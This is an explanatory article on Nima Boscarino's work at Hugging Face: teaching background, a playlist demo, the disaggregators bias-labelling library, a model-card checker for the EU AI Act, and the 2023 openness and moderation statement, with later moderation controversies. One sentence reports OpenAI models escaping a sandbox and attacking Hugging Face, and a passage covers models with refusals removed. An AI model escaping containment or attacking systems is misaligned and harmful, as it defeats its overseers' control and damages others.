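# Nima Boscarino: developer advocacy and ethics engineering at Hugging Face

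## From teaching web development to Hugging Face, up to 2022

Nima Boscarino is a software engineer and educator who taught web development in Vancouver, later worked on ethics at the machine learning company Hugging Face, and then began a PhD in Communication and Science Studies at UC San Diego. Hugging Face runs the Hub, a website where people publish and download models, datasets and small demos. Most people who come across Boscarino's name will find it there, on beginner tutorials, the disaggregators library, a checker for model documentation, or the list of signatories to the company's 2023 statement on sharing models openly.

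Nima Boscarino's GitHub profile summarizes their career in a few lines, without dates. Their teaching years are easier to trace than their time at Hugging Face because Lighthouse Labs, the coding bootcamp that employed them, published an interview with them online.

### Teaching in Vancouver

That interview, Lighthouse Labs' *Teacher Feature Nima Boscarino*, dates from around the end of 2018. Boscarino had recently graduated in computer science from Simon Fraser University, having switched from applied physics after a compulsory coding course. They began teaching at Canada Learning Code, an organisation that promotes digital literacy, first as a mentor and then as an instructor, and spent part of 2018 travelling across the country to teach at conferences for school teachers. They had also done some engineering work at a "smart transit" startup, on an eight-month student placement at an environmental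 consulting firm, and on a student newspaper's website. After about a year as a part-time instructor and mentor at Lighthouse Labs, Boscarino was due to become a full-time instructor in January 2019.

The bootcamp day ran from 10 a.m. to 9 p.m., and Boscarino warned applicants about the mental stress as well as the workload. Boscarino had a background in theatre before computer science, and described teaching as the closest they could get to performing within computer science. Four or five of the lectures had a Kanye West theme. Boscarino argued that students do much of their learning alone, so a teacher's job is to make them want to learn, and that a bootcamp's real advantage over self-study is the other people in the room.

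Boscarino also criticized the standard advice that beginners should build a project, because people just learning to code "don't necessarily know what a 'project' is". They suggested going to events, meeting people, picking up ideas there, and starting with something silly before trying to make something useful. Boscarino's first Hugging Face projects follow that advice fairly closely.

A second Lighthouse Labs page, undated, lists Boscarino as the school's Lead Instructor in Vancouver. Lighthouse Labs' *Canada Learning Code with Nima Boscarino*, the transcript of a short promotional clip, contains the earliest easily found statement of Boscarino's views on technology and society. Boscarino argued that private companies shape how everyone lives, that the people who build the products bring a particular mindset to the work, and that the consequences fall on "involuntary stakeholders" who never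 agreed to take part. Boscarino's solution was to bring people from many more backgrounds into the tech sector and to make as many people as possible, especially young people, literate in technology.

This argument has a gap. A more varied workforce gives a say to the people who join it, but it is less clear what those outside it gain. Literacy is supposed to help them, yet Boscarino did not explain how a literate outsider would change what a company builds. A clip of a minute or two for a charity campaign perhaps leaves little room for that explanation. Still, Boscarino was concerned about the people affected by what companies build before taking the ethics job.

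### The move to Hugging Face

Boscarino's move to Hugging Face is hard to date. Their GitHub profile lists only one job title, "Ethics Engineer", in the past tense. Neither that profile nor their Hugging Face profile gives employment dates or uses the title "developer advocate". A post on the company's blog shows that Boscarino was working there by July 13, 2022. The newest model on their Hugging Face profile dates from October 2022 and the newest dataset from March 30, 2023, but these dates don't establish when the job ended, because people can upload to the Hub without working for Hugging Face and staff can go for months without uploading anything.

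"Developer advocate" is still a fair description of Boscarino's work in 2022, whatever his official title was. A developer advocate helps programmers outside a company use its tools, mostly by writing tutorials, building example projects and answering questions in public. Hugging Face had people in the role. *Episode #179* of the podcast Practical AI introduced one of Boscarino's colleagues as a "developer advocate engineer" who creates a lot of content. Omar Sanseviero, who created the company's developer advocacy team, writes on his personal site that every day was different. He might spend one day rushing to get Meta's Llama 2 model ready for release and another learning a new technique and writing about it.

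The tools in question mostly sit on the Hub, which stores everything in repositories, meaning folders that keep a history of their changes. *Hugging Face Ecosystem* (2026), a guide for beginners, sorts them into three types:

| Repository | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights, the configuration files and the model card |
| Dataset | Data for training or testing models |
| Space | A small web application, usually a demo of a model or a tool |

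A model card is the document that goes out with a model and sets down its intended use, how its makers trained and evaluated it, and its limits. On the Hub it is simply the repository's README file, so whoever uploads the model writes it, well or badly. Spaces matter for a different reason. A model on its own is a file that only a programmer can run, whereas anyone with a browser can try a Space. Sanseviero counts over 400,000 of them after two years of growth from 500. (He dates their launch to the end of 2022, which must be a slip, since Boscarino was already publishing on Spaces that July.)

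### A playlist generator as a lesson

Boscarino's best-documented piece of advocacy is a Space that turns a line of text into a list of songs. Hugging Face's July post, *Building a Playlist Generator with Sentence Transformers* (2022), explains how Boscarino made it. The post's code loads the data from their Hub account.

The demo depends on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. A good embedding model gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Sentence Transformers is a free software library that produces embeddings. Boscarino had a collection of song lyrics and planned to embed them in advance, then embed whatever a visitor typed and find the lyrics with the closest embeddings.

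Boscarino arbitrarily picked a model from a family trained on Bing search queries that also did well on other kinds of text, explaining that no particular performance score mattered for this purpose. The model processes only the first 512 word pieces (words or fragments of words) of a text, and many songs are longer than that, so Boscarino split each song into verses and embedded every verse separately.

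This fix created a new problem, because the search now returned verses and several of the best matches could come from the same song. Boscarino fetched the 20 closest verses and removed repeated songs. They chose 20 by trial and error, and it almost always left at least nine different songs, the number they wanted to display. They reported that search worked "much better" with verses than with whole songs, but gave no measurement. That is fine for a toy project, and a beginner probably learns more from an honest "I picked one" than from a table of scores.

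The second half of the post covers the web page, which Boscarino built with Gradio, a library for making such pages in Python alone. The page had a text box, already filled with "Running wild and free", and a button underneath. The button passed the text to a function that ran the search and returned the song titles as a set of options. Visitors could then pick a song and read its lyrics, a step Boscarino added to give people some idea of why the search had chosen those songs. The lyrics were a partial explanation at best, because the page did not mark which verse had matched. Boscarino listed highlighting the verse among the improvements there had not been time to make.

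In *Very cool!*, a comment thread on the Space, a user called radames suggested turning the results into Spotify playlists and got the reply "Oooh great idea!" Another visitor praised the interface. Much of a developer advocate's work consists of small exchanges like these.

Boscarino published the verse embeddings and the table linking them to songs, and invited readers to play with both. The lyrics stayed in a private dataset, which the demo accessed with Boscarino's own token. Boscarino did not explain in the post why the lyrics were private. Hugging Face's later listing of Boscarino's activity marks the demo's Space with "Runtime error".

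After making the silly demo, and before explaining its code in the July post, Boscarino published what they called a reflection on using projects "as effective learning experiences". This is probably the tutorial *Liftoff! How to get started with your first ML project*, the last article listed on their Hugging Face profile. As a bootcamp instructor, Boscarino had thought that beginners did not know what a project was. If the reflection is that tutorial, they had now given beginners an example and a guide to learning from it.

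The rest of the account's activity in those months looks experimental. Between late August and early October 2022, Boscarino uploaded or updated models for cutting objects out of images, filling in frames between two pictures and classifying photographs. Several have the names of other people's research systems. An undated Space is named WEAT, the usual abbreviation for a test of bias in word embeddings. The profile also shows membership of groups for two 2022 research conferences (ECCV and NAACL), a Vancouver machine learning group and a group called "nima-classroom-test". The memberships show only that the account joined these groups, but together they are consistent with Boscarino having spent time on events and classes.

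### The Ethics and Society group

One of those badges is for Society & Ethics, the group that connects the tutorials to the later work. The group introduced itself on September 22, 2022, in Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1*. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, signed the newsletter as "Meg" on behalf of the "Ethics and Society regulars".

Mitchell said the company was founded on the values of collaboration, responsibility and transparency. She said reproducibility came later, when researchers began to keep their models and data on the Hub, and that the Hub's growth then led staff to add documentation requirements and free courses. She declined to list any further general principles. The regulars would work out values for each project, based on its context and the effects they could foresee.

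The regulars were an open group of people from across the company who met as equals, and Mitchell called it "critical that we are not a dedicated team". She reasoned that a company makes decisions in line with its values only if everyone involved learns about the ethical stakes and shares responsibility for them. A separate ethics department lets everyone else avoid that responsibility. The drawback is that nobody in an open group has to do the work or has the authority to stop a release, and Mitchell did not explain who would decide if the regulars and a product team disagreed. The open membership presumably made it easier to join for someone like Boscarino, an engineer and teacher who did not yet appear to have an ethics title.

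The newsletter's examples were mostly practical. Anyone on the Hub could now comment publicly on a model, dataset or Space, and that same week the company had added a way to flag models and Spaces for ethical or legal problems. Other examples were a code of conduct, a library for evaluating models, code for finding skews in data, and a way to track the carbon emissions of training.

An earlier document better shows how ethics staff worked on another team's project. On May 19, 2022, Hugging Face published *Putting ethical principles at the core of the research lifecycle*, a charter for a team building models that handle both text and images. The machine learning researchers led the discussions, and specialists in ethics, data governance and privacy contributed. The twelve authors included Mitchell, Yacine Jernite and Giada Pistilli, but not Boscarino. The charter commits the team to fairness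 and to sharing its work openly, among other values, but acknowledges that these commitments can conflict. For instance, respect for privacy can rule out sharing a dataset. The charter proposes weighing risks and benefits case by case, as the regulars also did when they addressed openness in 2023.

Four people besides Boscarino recur in this work. Mitchell spoke for the regulars in the first newsletter. Pistilli, a philosopher, was Principal Ethicist at Hugging Face from May 2022 and led on content moderation, according to her résumé, *Giada Pistilli Resume*. Tech Policy Press' *Giada Pistilli* also describes her as overseeing the platform's moderation policy. Irene Solaiman worked on public policy and research into social impact, and was Head of Global Policy by December 2023, according to SCAI's conference biography, *Irene Solaiman* (2023). Jernite is mainly associated with the Machine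 Learning and Society team, whose history he later co-wrote.

That dedicated team was separate from the open circle of regulars. Hugging Face (2025) dates it to June 2022, three months before the first newsletter, and traces it to BigScience, an open research project of more than 1,000 participants that the company hosted until May 2022. Hugging Face's *Machine Learning and Society @ 🤗* describes the team as one contributor to wider ethics discussions in the company. By October 2025, Jernite, Pistilli and colleagues counted more than sixty pieces of research from the team, on the sustainability of AI, people's agency in dealing with it, and its economics and regulation.

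Boscarino's recorded activity in the group is that of an engineer. Hugging Face's activity log shows them in discussions on the group's public Space about a broken invitation link, a colleague's edits and a change to the application's code. Hugging Face used the Space to explain the group to outsiders and invite them into its chat channel. After the group had reviewed the demos people submitted, Hugging Face also sorted ethical work on the Hub into six categories. One category starts from the question "Does it work?" Its examples include well-documented model cards and test results broken down by group, and Boscarino later built software for both.

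## Software for examining datasets and model cards, 2022 to 2023

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a model's results separately for each group, because an average score can hide a group for whom the model works badly. In an invented example, a model classifies 1,000 pieces of text, 900 from one group and 100 from another, and gets 90% of them right overall. It gets 828 right in the larger group (92%) and 72 right in the smaller one (72%), so the error rate is 8% in the larger group and 28% in the smaller.

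It is often hard to tell which group each row of a dataset belongs to, because many datasets have no column for it. The disaggregators library, a small Python package from Hugging Face, tries to fill in the missing columns. Its package record, *disaggregators*, lists Boscarino as the contact. The record also describes the library as "community-driven", so other people may have written parts of it. The library has no clear release date, but Hugging Face's demo of it mentions Galactica, a model that Meta released in November 2022, so the demo is no older than that.

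### How the library labels text

The user chooses one or more modules, each covering one kind of group, and names the dataset column that holds the text. Boscarino's example uses film reviews from IMDB and the pronouns module. The library goes through the reviews row by row and adds three columns, for she/her, he/him and they/them, with true or false in every cell. To get a disaggregated score, the user then has to run their own model, keep the rows where a given column is true, and count the right answers.

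Argilla, which makes software for labelling data, listed five modules in a tutorial, *Add bias-equality features to datasets with disaggregators*:

| Module | What its columns stand for |
|---|---|
| Continent | Five continents, with North and South America as one |
| Religion | Christianity, Islam, Judaism and Buddhism |
| Age | Four stages of life, from child and youth to adult and senior |
| Pronoun | "He", "she" and "they" |
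| Gender | Male and female |

The labels depend on word matches, and one row can get several labels. The categories are crude, with no column for Hindus or people without a religion and only two values for gender. The package record also mentions modules for images, but all five of these modules work on text.

Argilla ran the age and gender modules on news stories and printed the first five results. The modules labeled a story about Mexico's central bank as true for child, youth and male, and one about the Trump administration as true for both child and senior. The age module probably treated lengths of time as people's ages. Hugging Face's demo shows that it uses spaCy, a language-processing library, to find "date" expressions in the text, which include phrases like "over the next five years".

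Pronouns have a similar problem. "The directors knew what they were doing" contains "they", so simple word matching marks the row as they/them. Someone using these labels to test how well a model handles text about non-binary people would mostly be measuring its performance on plurals. Hugging Face also got many false positives when it tried the continent module on LAION, a huge collection of captioned images, partly because fashion products often have the names of cities and countries. Word matching can also miss people. A review that refers to an actress only by her surname gets false in all three pronoun columns, because false means only that no word matched.

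Wrong labels of this kind tend to make a model look fairer than it is. In the 1,000-row example, the word matching might find all 100 rows of the smaller group but also include 100 rows from the larger one, where the model is right 92% of the time. The labelled group would then have 200 rows and 164 right answers, or 82%. The other 800 rows would still score 92%, so the measured gap would shrink from 20 points to 10 even though the model hadn't changed.

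Even when the labels are perfect, accuracy measured on a small group is imprecise. With only 100 rows, a measured accuracy of 72% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 63% and 81%. Combining two modules, for instance to look at older women, makes the groups even smaller.

### Changing the categories

Users who dislike the built-in categories can replace them. Hugging Face's demo does this for MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, many of which describe an imaginary patient. Four age labels are too coarse for medicine, so the demo swaps in eight from MeSH, the medical vocabulary of the US National Institutes of Health. The user writes out the labels and supplies a list of ages, called breakpoints, that separate them:

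| Label | Lower breakpoint |
|---|---|
| Infant | 0 |
| Preschool child | 2 |
| Child | 5 |
| Adolescent | 12 |
| Adult | 18 |
| Middle-aged | 44 |
| Aged | 64 |
| Aged 80 and over | 79 |

A question about a 30-year-old gets the adult label because the age falls between 18 and 44. The label is less clear when the age is exactly a breakpoint. MeSH's groups include preschool children (2 to 5 years old), children (6 to 12) and adolescents (13 to 18). If each breakpoint starts a new group, people aged 5, 12, 18, 44, 64 and 79 are placed one group too high, so a 79-year-old gets the label "80 and over". If each breakpoint belongs to the group below, those ages are labelled correctly, but two-year-olds become infants. This hardly matters in a demo, but it would in an evaluation of a model for paediatricians.

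The demo, which is unsigned, also shows how to write a new module from scratch. Its example addresses an old argument among programmers over whether to indent code with tabs or spaces, using data from The Stack, a collection of over six terabytes of source code. The module classifies a piece of code as using tabs if it contains at least one tab character, and as using spaces otherwise, even if the code has no indentation. The rule takes only a few lines, so a beginner can see all of it, including its faults.

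In the library's demo, Hugging Face warns users about false positives and says the age and gender modules are at "a very early 'proof of concept' stage". Argilla was less careful. One of its suggestions was to label only rows with no flags, on the assumption that they contain none of the biases in question. But an unflagged row is only one in which the library found no match, and discarding the flagged rows would remove much of the text that mentions people.

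### Checking model cards against a draft law

Boscarino's second tool examined documentation. It built on Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook*, written in 2022 by colleagues Ezi Ozoani, Marissa Gerchick and Margaret Mitchell. Boscarino is not a named author. The Guidebook came with a new template for model cards, instructions for filling it in, a tool for people who don't program, a user study and a literature review. It aimed for a single document that developers, students, policymakers and the people a model affects could all use.

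The Model Card Regulatory Check is a Space that tests whether a model card could also help a company comply with the EU AI Act, which was then still a draft. Most of what outsiders know about its purpose comes from *Model Card Regulatory Check*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI governance tools. The entry was public by May 17, 2023, when Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, linked to it in a note of the same title and praised Hugging Face's ethics team for "doing an amazing job".

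The tool's repository, Hugging Face's *model-card-regulatory-check*, has 30 commits, or saved changes, from two contributors, and Boscarino made the latest one. A Hugging Face staff member with the username "meg", presumably Mitchell, proposed new wording for the introduction in *Intro description wording change suggestions*, and Boscarino merged it. One commit message reads "For Ezi", presumably meaning Ozoani.

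A visitor picks a model from the Hub, uploads a card or pastes in its text. The app then runs four checks and shows a green tick or a stop sign for each, with the failed ones already opened to show the details. All four relate to Article 13 of the Act, on the information that must accompany a high-risk AI system. OECD's entry specifies the version of November 25, 2022, from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. The Council announced that it had adopted its position on December 6, in *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022). (The link in the app itself goes to the European Commission's original 2021 proposal.)

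The final Act keeps all four subjects. In the current wording, from the European Commission's *Article 13*, the nearest requirements are these:

| Check | Nearest requirement in Article 13 |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | What the system is for |
| General limitations | Its characteristics, capabilities and limits of performance |
| Computational requirements | The computing resources and hardware it needs |
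| Evaluation | Its level of accuracy, including the metrics |

Each check scans the file for particular headings. A model's intended purpose naturally belongs in the "Uses" section of Hugging Face's template. According to the *Annotated Model Card Template*, that section covers how people should use the model, who is likely to use or be affected by it, and which uses are out of scope. The limitations check looks for a heading about the model's limits, and the computational check looks for one about the computing the model requires. Judging by the commit message that introduced it, the evaluation check covers both evaluation and metrics.

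The tool evidently had trouble with real model cards. Another commit message mentions "tweaks" to make it work for T0pp, a language model from the BigScience project, and a third refers to a "bleed-over issue" in the intended purpose check, which may mean that the check was counting text from one section as part of another. Boscarino's last commit added test cases from the card of a question-answering model.

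Headings are easy to check, but they are weak evidence of a card's quality. A card with only the word "None" under the heading "Limitations" would pass a check for headings. A stricter check could reject very short sections, but it couldn't establish whether a claimed accuracy of 95% was true, or whether the developer had tested the model on anything like the data it would process in use. Article 13 requires information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear", and someone has to read the card, and often test the model, to judge whether it meets that standard.

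The tool can also fail a good card. Hugging Face warned that the tool expects a "very strict" layout, works only in English and may not handle HTML. It also ignores the machine-readable metadata at the top of a card, so a developer who gave test scores only there would get no credit for them. Visitors who disagreed with a result could press a button that saved the card's text to a private dataset. The button did not record which of the four results they disputed or why, so Boscarino would have had to work that out from the card.

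A developer could pass all four checks and still fall far short of compliance. Article 13 also covers the provider's contact details, foreseeable risks, human oversight and, where relevant, the keeping of logs. When appropriate, developers must report how a system performs for "specific persons or groups of persons". The disaggregators software was meant to help produce this kind of result, but none of the four checks is named for this requirement. The Article applies to high-risk systems, whereas a model card describes a model. The app's ready-made examples include BLOOM and RoBERTa, general language models that might be used in high-risk systems or in other products.

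Hugging Face called the app a prototype and "NOT a commercial or legal product". The argument for it in the OECD's catalogue is that compliance for a high-risk system could cost tens or hundreds of thousands of euros, which is a lot for a startup, and a quick automatic check might save developers and inspectors some of that. Another argument is that it might give developers a reason to write better cards. This is doubtful while the app tests for headings, since the easiest way to pass is to add them. The tool still seems useful as a reminder of what is missing from a card.

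There is little evidence of how much people used it. The catalogue entry lists no use cases. The Space was still running about a year after Boscarino's last commit, but later showed "Runtime error". Boscarino was also active in a repository called "model-card-webhook-test". A webhook is an automatic message that one program sends another when something changes. Judging only by its name, the repository may have been an attempt to process cards whenever their owners edited them.

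### Later tools and the delayed law

Other researchers extended automatic checks to whole AI products. A product usually combines several models and datasets, often from different makers, so one model's card can't show whether the whole product complies. *Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) proposed gathering information about every component and analyzing it together to predict the product's overall level of compliance. A developer could then see at once whether swapping one dataset for another changed the prediction, or check a component before downloading it from Hugging Face. This addresses a weakness of the earlier tool, but the prediction still depends on people describing their components honestly.

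The 2025 TechOps templates are for documenting data, models and applications throughout a system's life. Their developers tested them on real examples and collected feedback from users. Kapitsaki's *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examines how ready the datasets on Hugging Face are for regulation.

As of December 2026, Article 13 still does not apply. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for systems that fall under EU product-safety laws. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the date moved because technical standards and guidance were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Since Boscarino worked with the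 draft, the Article's term for the recipients of information has also changed from "users" to "deployers", meaning the organisations that put a system to use.

Some other transparency rules do apply, which can cause confusion, but the Model Card Regulatory Check is unrelated to them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, Article 50 took effect on August 2, 2026. It requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system and to put machine-readable marks on generated content, and it requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. Providers of some systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to add the marks.

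### Smaller contributions to datasets

Boscarino also took part in a few other projects on bias and data, though the evidence is thin. According to Hugging Face's activity log, they joined a discussion about how a set of face images was generated with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. The dataset belongs to the group Stable Diffusion Bias Eval, of which Boscarino was a member. They also belonged to the group for the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which collects failures of AI systems, and were active on its bias-detection Space. An undated Space on their own account is called "pseudo_perplexity", the name of a measure of how well a language model predicts the words of a sentence. Researchers have used this measure to compare stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones.

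The last of these projects is the Ethics and Society group's copy of the LILA camera-trap dataset, a collection of wildlife photographs from cameras triggered by passing animals. The log records that Boscarino was active on it, but not whether Boscarino prepared the data, fixed something or answered a question.

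## The 2023 statement on ethical openness and moderation

In the spring of 2023, Boscarino and eight colleagues explained how Hugging Face intended to keep sharing models openly while limiting the harm some of them cause. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists its authors in descending order of contribution, with Irene Solaiman first, Giada Pistilli second and Boscarino third. It is unclear who wrote which part. Five of the nine, including Boscarino, signed it on behalf of all the ethics regulars, so its claims are a shared position.

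Boscarino does not appear to have published any statement of their own on AI risk, regulation or alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). Hugging Face's list of its submissions to governments from 2022 to 2026 names only Solaiman, Margaret Mitchell and the chief executive, Clem Delangue. The Model Card Regulatory Check dealt with a draft law, but building it does not imply that Boscarino supported that law.

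### The argument

The authors first argued that open development "decentralizes power so that many people can collectively work on AI" that fits their own needs and values. They accepted that it also means less control over risk. In a draft, this concession links to Solaiman's own paper, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which treats release as a range of options from fully closed to fully open.

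They rejected an "all-or-nothing" view of release. The same model can be useful in one setting and harmful in another, and the harm often falls on minority communities, so they wanted to judge each case by where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. They also wanted more ways to control sharing. Some already existed, such as licences that allow free use except for listed purposes, model cards for the most-downloaded models, and a "Not For All Audiences" tag that puts a warning in front of violent or sexual content.

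This is a reasonable position, but it settles few cases in advance. The authors gave no example of a model they would refuse to host and didn't define "high risk", so two members of staff could agree with every sentence in the statement and still reach opposite decisions about the same model.

### Six kinds of ethical work

The newsletter also promoted good examples. The regulars intended their six categories as a way to talk about ethics without jargon, and Hugging Face featured projects under each of them on the group's page:

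| Category | What the work does | A featured project |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | Looks for failures, protects privacy and tells users about limits | The disaggregators demo |
| Consentful | Supports the self-determination of people who use or are affected by a technology | Sentiment analysis on text that stays encrypted |
| Socially conscious | Helps social, environmental or scientific efforts | A rescue map for the earthquake in Morocco |
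| Sustainable | Reduces or measures the ecological cost of machine learning | A tool for comparing carbon emissions |
| Inclusive | Widens the range of people who build and benefit | A translator from Spanish to Quechua |
| Inquisitive | Questions inequities and power structures | A tool that makes Spanish text gender-neutral |

A project can do well in one category and badly in another. For example, a small model trained on people's private photographs without permission might use very little electricity. "Inquisitive" work can include discussion of the role of openness in AI research, so the page could include critics of the company's own position. But the categories only help people find good work, and Hugging Face relied mainly on reports from users to deal with harmful work.

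### What happens to a reported model

A logged-in user reports a model through the menu on its page and explains why. *Moderation*, Hugging Face's current guide, lists the available reasons as an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" or something else. As in 2023, the report opens a public discussion on the model's page. The owner can reply there, and the newsletter asked owners to make "reasonable efforts" to deal with reports.

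If the community flags a model as high risk, the company considers four responses:

| Response | Effect | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Lower visibility | The model is less prominent in feeds and the trending list, but people can still download it | Hugging Face |
| Gating | People must request access or accept conditions before downloading | The owner, at Hugging Face's request |
| Making it private | The general public can no longer see the model | The owner, at Hugging Face's request |
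| Disabling access | Nobody can download the model from that page | Hugging Face |

The draft was firmer about gating, listing it as something Hugging Face would do itself, whereas in the published version the company asks the owner to turn gating on. Presumably the company can disable access if an owner refuses, but the authors did not say so, and they set no deadline for a reply.

Public reports let other users add evidence or correct a mistaken complaint, and everyone can see whether the owner responded. This suits a broken file or a wrong licence, but it is a poor fit for a woman who discovers a model that makes sexual images of her, because she has to draw attention to it on the page where people download it. Reports about comments, by contrast, go to Hugging Face's moderation team.

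### A report in May 2023

A user filed one of these reports against WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, a language model published without the usual refusals, under the heading "Legal issue(s)". The report dates from May 8 or earlier, because a later thread praising the model's maker, *You're doing gods work son* (Delcos, 2023), opened that day. Hugging Face's activity log shows that Boscarino took part in the discussion of the report, but not what they wrote or whether they took a side.

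On May 11, *update license* (Ezi, 2023) proposed changing the model's listed licence from Apache 2.0, which permits almost any use, to "other". Ezi is presumably Boscarino's colleague Ezi Ozoani. The model was based on LLaMA, which Meta had released for research only, so the uploader probably could not grant the rights in the Apache licence. That may have been the legal issue in the report, but the report's title is too vague to confirm it.

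The page later listed the licence as "other". If the complaint was about licensing, the process seems to have fixed a narrow problem, but the correction did not change the model's behaviour. A reporter at 404 Media, a technology news site, found that the model offered suggestions when given a request about persecuting a minority, which ChatGPT had refused to answer. The model was still on the Hub in February 2025, with 444 likes. Staff evidently knew about it, so Hugging Face apparently did not consider a lack of refusals enough reason to remove a model.

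### What removal cannot undo

The strongest of the four responses also has limits. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a newer model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it and uploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The skipped test doesn't show that the model was dangerous, and it may have been harmless, but Microsoft could not take back the copies.

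This shows a timing problem in the 2023 position. Gating works well if it is on from the first upload. The reporting process starts later, after anyone could have downloaded a copy, and by then the choice is much closer to the all-or-nothing one that the position was meant to avoid. Removal still makes a model harder for casual users to find, but it does little to stop determined ones.

### The case for and against open release

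Supporters of open models worry about who would control closed ones. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a program that removes models' refusals, said in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. Weidmann argued that existing power structures will become permanent if only the powerful have unrestricted models. This argument has force even for people who like safety training. A company can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, and its customers have to accept that, but a downloaded model keeps working and outsiders can study it without permission. Unrestricted models also have legitimate uses, such as security research and simulating attacks for the police.

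Keeping a model with its developer doesn't make it safe either. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026).

Delangue signed a letter that year urging the US government to support open models instead of restricting them. According to NVIDIA, more than 200 companies and organisations backed what is probably the same letter. Many signatories presumably earn money from people who build with open models, which is a reason to treat their arguments with some caution but doesn't refute them.

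The first argument against releasing a model's weights is that release is permanent. A developer who publishes them cannot watch for abuse, close accounts or fix a fault for everybody at once, as a chatbot's operator can, and other people can remove the model's refusals. In May 2026, NPR counted over 6,000 models on the Hub whose refusals had been removed by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024.

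Those models are also becoming more capable. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, put open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, described tests by Anthropic in which a recent open model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Without its safety restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in separate tests. These results make it hard to argue that open models are too weak to matter, but they don't show that attackers will have the advantage, because defenders can patch known flaws and use the same models to find new ones.

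Openness also raises the question of who gains power from it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of particular people, mostly on the rival site Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the models targeted women. These women gained nothing from the open release that gave downloaders this new ability, and they are a clear case of what Boscarino had called "involuntary stakeholders" while teaching in Vancouver.

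For most models, the benefits of openness probably outweigh the risks. The exceptions are models built mainly for abuse and models capable enough to give attackers serious help. The authors' middle course is better than either extreme as long as the host judges cases individually, because it can then treat these exceptions differently.

### Moderation in 2025 and 2026

Hugging Face revised its content policy soon after the newsletter. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent a core value, covering both what users see and how the platform's content represents people. The company preferred that users and owners settle conflicts together, with staff "intervening only when necessary".

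In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that after Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, its users copied more than 5,000 of them to the Hub. The uploaders used bland names such as "Test model" and kept an index on a separate website. Hugging Face had no explicit rule against recreating a real person's likeness, but the reporter pointed to the "consentful" category as a standard the company had set for itself.

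The disguise was fairly weak. Civitai identified each file by a hash, a digital fingerprint that exact copies share. Hugging Face could in principle have searched for those hashes, though changing a file slightly would defeat the search.

Asked about similar models, Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said its team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines". She invited people to report such content on the platform or by email, which at least gives victims a private route. After Transformer published *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face removed some of the models the reporter had listed, but left others up and did not ban the main uploaders.

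Regulators have since added firmer duties. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, warned Hugging Face that people were using models from the Hub to make child sexual exploitation material. The company then changed its terms. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks such documents, recorded the new wording in August 2026. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that it could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce the rule when it learns of a breach, and eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't. This partly addresses the timing problem, because the duty starts before anyone can download a copy. It does not extend to sexual deepfakes of adults, which the ordinary content policy covers.

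Spaces should be easier to control than downloaded models, since they run on the Hub and Hugging Face can switch them off. Yet *Unmoderated by Design*, a July 2026 audit by the research group AI Forensics, found evidence of output moderation in only 3% of the Spaces it examined. The group also set up its own Spaces. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualize someone, or about three in five requests overall. Some targeted minors. These figures cover one kind of image tool, not the whole Hub, but Hugging Face's policy already prohibited the conduct they describe.

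In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically found Spaces capable of producing such images, which suggests that the company could do more than wait for reports. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that the European Commission was examining the audit's findings. The Hub has some automatic checks. eSafety's guide to Hugging Face mentions a partner company that scans models for malicious code, but this protects people who download a model and doesn't affect what images the model can make.

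Hugging Face's treatment of models for cyberattacks has also been uneven. Its policy bans models designed to gain unauthorized access or write malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either. In October 2026 the company took down one model advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found others with similar advertising still available in November, along with a related model from the same uploader that users could get by accepting conditions. The company did not explain why it had removed only one. There may be good reasons, but outsiders can't tell whether the company carefully judged each case or a moderator simply missed the other models.

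Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. According to Taha (2026), in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*, Nvidia promised to keep the Hub an open platform and not to require developers to use Nvidia hardware.

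## Indigenous data, federated learning and research on consent, 2022 to 2026

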